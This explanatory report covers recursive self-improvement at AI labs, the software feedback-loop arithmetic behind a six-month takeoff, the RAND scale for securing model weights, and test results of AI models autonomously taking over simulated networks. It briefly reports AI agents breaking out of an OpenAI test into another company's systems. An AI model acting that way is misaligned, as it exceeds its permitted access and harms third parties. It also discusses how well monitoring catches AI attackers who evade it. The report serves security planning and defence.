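# Recursive self-improvement and the cybersecurity of AI development: what a six-month takeoff would demand of defenders

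## The scenario and what there is to protect

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build even more capable ones. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became a practical concern only in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own models to do parts of their research. A company that got the process running quickly would hold some of the world's most valuable digital property, and it might have only a few months to secure it.

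### From assisted research to recursive self-improvement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from its early stages. AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026 defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research and development work to AI. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, write and run code, fix research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this cycle, when it needs no human intervention.

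Other definitions are looser. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the term to everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. It also includes feedback loops whose gains soon fizzle out, and AI systems that build an entirely new system instead of editing their own files. A definition this broad is open to an objection raised in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), which asks what exactly the "self" is. An intermediate definition is more useful for security: AI systems do most or all of the work of building more capable successors, which then do the same. This covers labs where a dozen people still sign off on experiments, because they have nearly the same secrets to lose as labs where nobody does.

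It is harder to tell such a lab from one that merely uses AI heavily. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to separate routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by how much of the work AI takes over. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger part of the next round. Feedback alone is not enough to tell them apart, since better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools.

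The share of code that AI writes is a poor proxy for this. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, yet in August AI completed only 26% of the company's R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision. In *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) cites critics who see the whole milestone as coding automation. Scribner concluded in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

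The underlying argument comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later; Ord traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Good's argument does not establish how fast the explosion would be, and speed matters most to a defender.

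### The six-month clock

In a six-month takeoff, AI systems go from doing nearly all the research at a leading lab to being far beyond the best human researchers in about six months. This is a planning assumption. By Anthropic's figure of 26%, the six months had not yet begun in August 2026.

The start of the takeoff may be hard to date. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Even inside the company, the share of research done by AI rises gradually, so a security team might recognise the start some weeks late and have five months left.

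Published scenarios range from months to many years. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near the fast end. In its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), China steals the leading US company's best model early in 2027, and by December the company's newest model can speed up AI research a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are more cautious. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that the returns to research stay near recent estimates and no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Six months looks fast by comparison, though the two timelines aren't directly comparable because theirs measures the pace of research and the six-month clock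 ends at a level of ability.

At the slow end, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI labour, and the acceleration fades. Experts have not settled which of these to expect. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University policy research centre, records where specialists at a workshop agreed and disagreed about how far the automation could go. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

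The case for planning around six months is therefore that preparing too slowly could do irreversible harm. A company that prepares for six months but has five years will have spent money early and restricted its researchers before it needed to, and these drawbacks grow with the strictness of the defences. But if it prepares for five years and has only six months, a thief may steal its most capable model, and the company can't undo the theft.

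### Five assets, and three ways to harm them

An attacker can copy an asset (theft), alter it (tampering) or put it out of use (disruption). Security engineers call the matching protections confidentiality, integrity and availability. How much each protection matters depends on the asset.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The most widely used study in this area, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they condense the data, research and computing power that went into training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. Running a stolen model takes only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights. Theft is also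 permanent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had irreversibly leaked, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, which helps the defender because an unauthorised copy requires a large transfer that a lab can watch for or throttle. Most work with a model does not require free access to the full file, so a lab can also put the weights behind interfaces that return answers and resist copying.

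Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI better or cheaper to train and run, are far smaller than model weights. Dean compares 1 kilobyte a month (a few paragraphs of text) for a useful theft of secrets with 2 terabytes for a theft of weights. Dean describes the difference as a factor of about a million, but those figures give a factor of two billion. Dean also estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading US company have fairly broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. RAND's 2024 study left these insights out partly because engineers can remember a model's architecture. In 2026 RAND gave algorithmic insights their own security scale.

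The training infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, networks, software and data pipelines on which a lab trains and tests its models. During a takeoff, the AI systems doing the research would also run on it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, the computing power available to a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Shutting down the machines would therefore do far more damage than at an ordinary software firm, because it would stop all of these AI researchers from working. The lost time would also be hard to recover. Large training runs can take three months or more, so one ruined run could use up half of a six-month takeoff. A rival state with no hope of catching up might settle for disruption, and Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of a decisive lead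 could push rivals towards pre-emptive action.

Training data was long the least exclusive of these assets. Much of it came from public websites or commercial data sellers, as RAND observed, and a thief could often gather similar data without breaking in. But labs have begun to produce data that nobody else has, because recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Tampering is a larger worry than theft, because an attacker who alters the data can shape the model trained on it. If that model helps to build its successor, the effects may carry over. Scribner reports research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data.

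Model outputs are everything a model produces, from answers to customers to agents' experiment logs. RAND lists "distillation" as a method of attack, in which an outsider trains another model to imitate a model's answers. This captures some of the original's ability without access to the weights. Inside an automated lab, the outputs also include the research itself. New algorithmic insights would first appear in the code and written results that AI agents pass to one another, often before any person had read them.

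### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How well a lab must protect these things depends on who wants them. RAND sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the defences needed against each. The figures below follow Dean's restatement of the scale.

| Attacker | Typical operation | Budget | Team | Duration | Matching defence |
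|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur or untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Several days | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 | An individual professional or a capable group | Several weeks | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | About 10 experienced professionals | Several months | SL3 |
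| OC4 | Standard operations by foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Up to $10 million | About 100 people with varied expertise | About a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | SL5 |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including information security specialists from national security agencies and senior staff at leading AI companies. It compiled 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The scale includes defences against a method starting at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a lab can be well defended against criminals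 and still lack whole categories of protection it would need against a state adversary.

The scale has limits that matter for a takeoff. RAND built it for the theft of weights and left tampering and disruption out of scope, so reaching SL4 doesn't show that a lab can prevent its training data from being corrupted. Each feasibility score also describes a single operation, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. Dean's table puts OC4 operations at more than 100 a year worldwide. The experts also agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the two classes most likely to be interested in a lab close to superhuman AI.

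An OC5 operation takes years, so a state that began planning one on the first day of a six-month takeoff would, at its usual pace, be too late. But the leading AI companies are already obvious targets, so a careful defender would assume that the most capable attackers had started well before the takeoff began, and that some might already have a recruited employee or hidden access to the network.

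### Value rises faster than protection

These assets gain value fastest when defenders have the least time to improve their protection. At ten times today's pace, five weeks of research adds about as much progress as a year does now, so a theft in the fifth month would take far more than the same theft in the first. Rivals would also have a stronger motive to steal. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Stolen weights would go out of date just as quickly, which limits the value of a single copy. That limit is weak for a state with large data centres of its own, because it could use the stolen model to do research.

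Some defences could speed up too. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. But the strongest protections include physical limits on how fast data can leave a building, completely isolated networks and new kinds of secure hardware, which people have to design, manufacture and install. RAND judged in 2024 that labs could take most of the urgent basic steps within about a year, but that defences against the most capable states might take five years. Dean forecasts that moving from SL3 to SL5 for weights would take about twelve months, even with top-priority government support and AI systems of superhuman skill in cybersecurity. Dean also reports a poll at AI security workshops in which answers leaned towards more than six months for SL5. On any of these estimates, a lab that began work on SL5 at the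 start of the takeoff would not finish before it ended.

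## How AI research could speed up enough to fit into six months

Defences that take a year to build come too late only if AI research can speed up enough to produce a takeoff in six months. New chips and data centres take longer than that to design and build, so extra hardware could not explain such a pace. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop in AI software from two others, one in chip design and one in chip production. Only the software loop could fit into six months, because a lab can run better software on the machines it already has.

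### The software feedback loop

The most useful models of this loop come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a lab whose AI can do every task in AI research and whose stock of chips is fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware: the design of the models, the training methods, the data, and the tools built around a finished model.

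If the lab's AI researchers find a way to halve the computing power each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. This larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which makes room for a still larger workforce, and so on. Some improvements make each AI better at research instead of reducing the computing power it needs. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as one doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

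The AI workforce could be large from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips that trained a frontier model in early 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

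Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against the speed-up. Eth and Davidson illustrate how the two effects combine by measuring research in papers. If the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and the second takes six, a workforce that has only doubled needs 50% longer for the second doubling. If the second takes three papers, the doubled workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time the first took.

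Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever done in the field) doubles once. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows when r is below 1.

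If one doubling of total research yields r doublings of software, then one doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice the workforce does that research, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

### Eight doublings

If the first doubling after full automation takes one month, small differences in r soon matter a great deal:

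| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for eight doublings (256-fold) | Doublings completed in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 16 months | 4 (16-fold) |
| 1 | The same | 8 months | 6 (64-fold) |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 5.5 months | 9 (512-fold) |

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that pace, eight doublings would take 64 months, compared with 5.5 months in the automated lab if r is 1.2.

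This comparison probably overstates the compression. Epoch's figure covers only training efficiency, so it leaves out many of the new abilities that models gain from better fine-tuning and tools. Eth and Davidson's rough guess, which includes those gains, was four software doublings a year, which would reduce the 64 months to 24. The example therefore compresses roughly two to five years of software progress into less than six months.

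The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson thought efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed that it might double every month or two once AI took over the research. They chose one month largely for illustration. If the first doubling takes two months, eight doublings at r = 1.2 take 11 months, and the lab misses the six-month window.

Even if r were below 1, a lab whose AI could already do all of its research would make fast progress in the first months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in leading systems when they wrote, which came from better hardware and higher spending as well as better software.

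### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r from the past, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human research effort grew. Nobody has measured it in an automated lab. Epoch's most relevant published estimate is for computer vision, with a central value of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It uses the number of researchers publishing in the field as a proxy for effort. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for computer vision.

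Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r. They argue that methods applied after training might double it, and that new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. These adjustments are judgements, and they strongly affect the conclusion, because the range for computer vision already runs from a slowdown to a rapid acceleration.

In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a lower and wider range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. Their model also includes the initial jump in speed, the inefficiency of many researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of what software can do. They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more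 than ten years into the same period.

The simple formula behind the table has none of these features, and it breaks down at higher values of r. At 1.4, the doubling times never add up to more than 5.6 months, so progress would become infinite before the six months ended. In practice, r would fall as software approached its physical limits. The formula also assumes that ten researchers do in one month what one researcher does in ten months. Eth and Davidson note that a more realistic assumption would bring progress closer to steady exponential growth at both high and low values of r.

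The calculation also leaves out training time. At r = 1.2, the eighth doubling takes less than two weeks, but a large training run can take three months. The lab would have to get most of its later gains from changes that don't need full retraining, such as fine-tuning, or from methods that shorten training. Eth and Davidson think this is plausible because better algorithms have repeatedly cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

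The hardest unknown to resolve is how software improvements translate into ability. The six-month period ends when AI is far beyond the best human researchers, and nobody knows how many doublings that would take. Eight is a convenient example, but the true number could be much lower or higher.

### Evidence from inside the labs

The closest outside look at whether research is speeding up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, between mid-August and late October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but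 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

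Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

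METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up, which is also why a rival would want to steal it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

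A doubling implies that individual researchers have sped up by far more than that. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and thinks its result meets the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. The calculation uses "effective compute", a single measure that combines computing power and better algorithms. METR's earlier forecasting study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), defines the gap between two models in effective compute as how much more computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model.

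If effective compute starts growing twice as fast while computing power grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra puts this at two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas are also running out faster than before, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. That agreement is suggestive, but self-reports of productivity can be badly wrong, and Cotra says the true requirement could be substantially higher or lower.

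Cotra's estimate roughly indicates how far Anthropic was from the opening pace in the worked example. If algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before, software would double about every three to four months based on Epoch's historical figure, or every four to six weeks based on Eth and Davidson's guess of four doublings a year. The latter is close to the one month that the example assumes. These numbers mix several different measures, so they show only that a one-month doubling is within the range of current estimates.

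METR's other main series tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR had first estimated the doubling time at seven months, but had already lowered that to about 3.5 months for models released in 2025, in an earlier update described in the post *METR Time Horizons*. So progress was fast but had not recently sped up, at least for public models.

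Time horizons are also hard to compare across the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models are now well past the two-to-30-minute range, so it does not explain their recent gains.

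In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they expect AI to manage, and a higher completion rate does not show how much faster the company's research as a whole is moving.

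In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

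Google had released several models between the two statements, so both could be true. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "recursive self-improvement" in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on a measured trend.

The internal data also give reason to doubt forecasts that extend benchmark trends. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks in the *AI 2027* scenario were over 100 times as long as either company's. The length of tasks completed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. These results are strong evidence against assuming that AI with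 a 27-hour horizon can do a day of a researcher's work, but weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns how quickly new models improve.

### Whether chips would hold the research back

Eth and Davidson give the most attention to the objection about computing power. The number of AI researchers can grow without more chips, but they have to share the existing chips with their experiments. The historical estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments.

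If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the workforce while computing power for experiments stays fixed raises research output by only about 41%. That halves the effective value of r. For computer vision, r falls from 1.4 to 0.7, so progress that looked explosive would slow down.

But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency halves that compute, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and r returns to 1.4. The disagreement depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson concede that tests on small models may reveal little about much more advanced ones. In that case, experiments would have to grow along with the models, and the compute savings would disappear.

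They also give reasons to expect that researchers would learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A very large AI workforce could check each design for errors before using any chips, stop a run as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods such as fine-tuning that need little computation. It could also turn to kinds of AI that rely less on experiments. All of this is plausible, but a planner can't tell from it how much computing power extra labour could replace.

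*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more labour can keep making up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, chips eventually limit progress. The basic model gave a value well above 1, while a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave a value close to zero. The same data thus supported either an explosion or a hard limit, depending on what the researchers assumed about the size of experiments.

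### Harder ideas and missing skills

Another objection is that good ideas get harder to find. The estimates of r already include the rate at which this happened in the past, so the objection matters only if the difficulty starts to rise faster. It must eventually do so, because there is a limit to how much better software can make a fixed set of chips perform.

Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far off, based on a comparison with the human brain. By their rough estimate, a person growing to adulthood uses about 10^24 computing operations, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings, and more if training runs continue to grow. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but on these numbers the limit would not matter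 until late in the worked example.

Tasks that AI does badly may be a more immediate obstacle. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work cannot be sped up or skipped, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this limiting case to analyze how much Anthropic's researchers have sped up, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. By the same arithmetic, if AI can do 95% of the work, output can increase at most 20-fold.

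Eth and Davidson use the same arithmetic to argue that research could speed up greatly before full automation. Once AI does 95% of the tasks, people can give the remaining 5% up to 20 times as much attention. This works only if researchers can switch to those tasks and the extra attention gets them done sooner.

The remaining tasks might resemble those that models handled poorly in METR's November tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that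 a choice was good.

These obstacles matter to a security team because they affect when a six-month takeoff would start as well as how fast it would go. If AI remains poor at choosing what to research, people will keep doing that part and the takeoff will not start. If AI learns to choose well while r is above 1 and small experiments remain informative, the lab could go from a moderate speed-up to a very large one within months.

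### What researchers expect

AI researchers are divided along similar lines. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 and published the results in 2026. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

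Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, public models will become a worse guide to how fast the leading lab is progressing.

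## How attackers and defenders change as AI improves

The skills that let AI speed up its own development also help it break into computers. Both kinds of work involve reading a lot of code, guessing how a system behaves, testing the guess and trying again. A lab entering a takeoff would therefore have one of the world's best hacking tools, and attackers might have something as good within months.

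### Results on AISI's test networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. The range it relied on in early 2026, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps from the starting point to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

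The Last Ones had no defensive software or defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from this test whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. It then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate office, management and research networks. The model has to take control of the research systems, and AISI deliberately left no way in.

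| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
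| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI published the last three results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

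*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on AISI's technical report to list several test conditions that helped the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. On the other hand, nobody guided the models, and AISI thinks guidance or a larger budget could have improved their results. The simulated company also had none of the old systems and careless users that make real networks easier to enter.

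The absence of defenders is the most important gap, though a security team may still miss an intrusion. Human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gained deep control of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

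Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was less alarming. It reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but its success rate at evasion tasks was about the same (52% against 51%). If that pattern holds, monitoring still has a good chance of catching an attacker whose other skills have improved sharply.

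The disagreement is partly about what counts as "hardened". OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can, without human help, build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can defeat a carefully configured network that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence that they could defeat a lab with a full security team.

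Skilled labour, which used to separate the lower classes of attacker on RAND's scale from the higher ones, has become much cheaper. An OC1 amateur's $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, and an OC3 group's $1 million would pay for almost 6,000. But the money would not buy such a group a recruited employee or a model without safeguards, so these attackers still could not do everything an intelligence agency can.

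Progress has also been quick on shorter tasks. AISI measures time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate, while METR uses 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is unclear by how much, because both models solved nearly all of AISI's long tasks, the longest of which takes an expert only 12 hours.

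### The defenders' head start

A lab that finishes a stronger model can use it to search its own systems for flaws before anyone outside has a model as good. It can also give other defenders access to the model. This gives defenders a head start until attackers catch up, and by mid-2026 both governments and AI companies were urging people to use that time.

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told governments and businesses to prepare quickly. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported its warning that the most advanced models could soon overcome current security know-how. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

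In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the fullest case for acting during the defenders' head start. AI agents had just broken out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argues that every company has accumulated serious flaws, from bugs in old code to permissions that nobody remembers granting, and that AI makes these easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Defenders can go first because the leading companies decide who gets their best models, and OpenAI had begun to release its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. Companies releasing models with downloadable weights were only a few months behind, so defenders had to find and fix as many flaws as possible before those companies caught up.

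Brockman also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run. OpenAI is training models to write code with far fewer flaws, and models good at mathematics could prove that a program has certain security properties. If that works, defenders could eliminate whole classes of flaw, while attackers would still have to find the remaining flaws one at a time.

Brockman's most concrete example is a personal website. GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, partly by moving the site to a different host. But the site had one owner, who could approve every change, and an hour's outage would have harmed nobody. A hospital or data centre can't rebuild its systems that casually. OpenAI sells the kind of tool Brockman recommends, although the post says competitors' tools would also work.

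OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* extends the argument to organisations that could not act alone. It asks AI companies to give defenders model access, money and hands-on help, and asks governments to pay for defence where essential services lack staff. It also suggests measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how fast they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. These measures are better than counting the flaws AI finds, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed.

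Some of this help has arrived. In November, OpenAI introduced a model for finding flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. The British government has also tested frontier models in its own cyber defence, and its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the trial.

### How much time the head start provides

Defenders' head start is long enough if they can find a flaw and get the fix onto every affected machine before attackers have a model that can exploit it.

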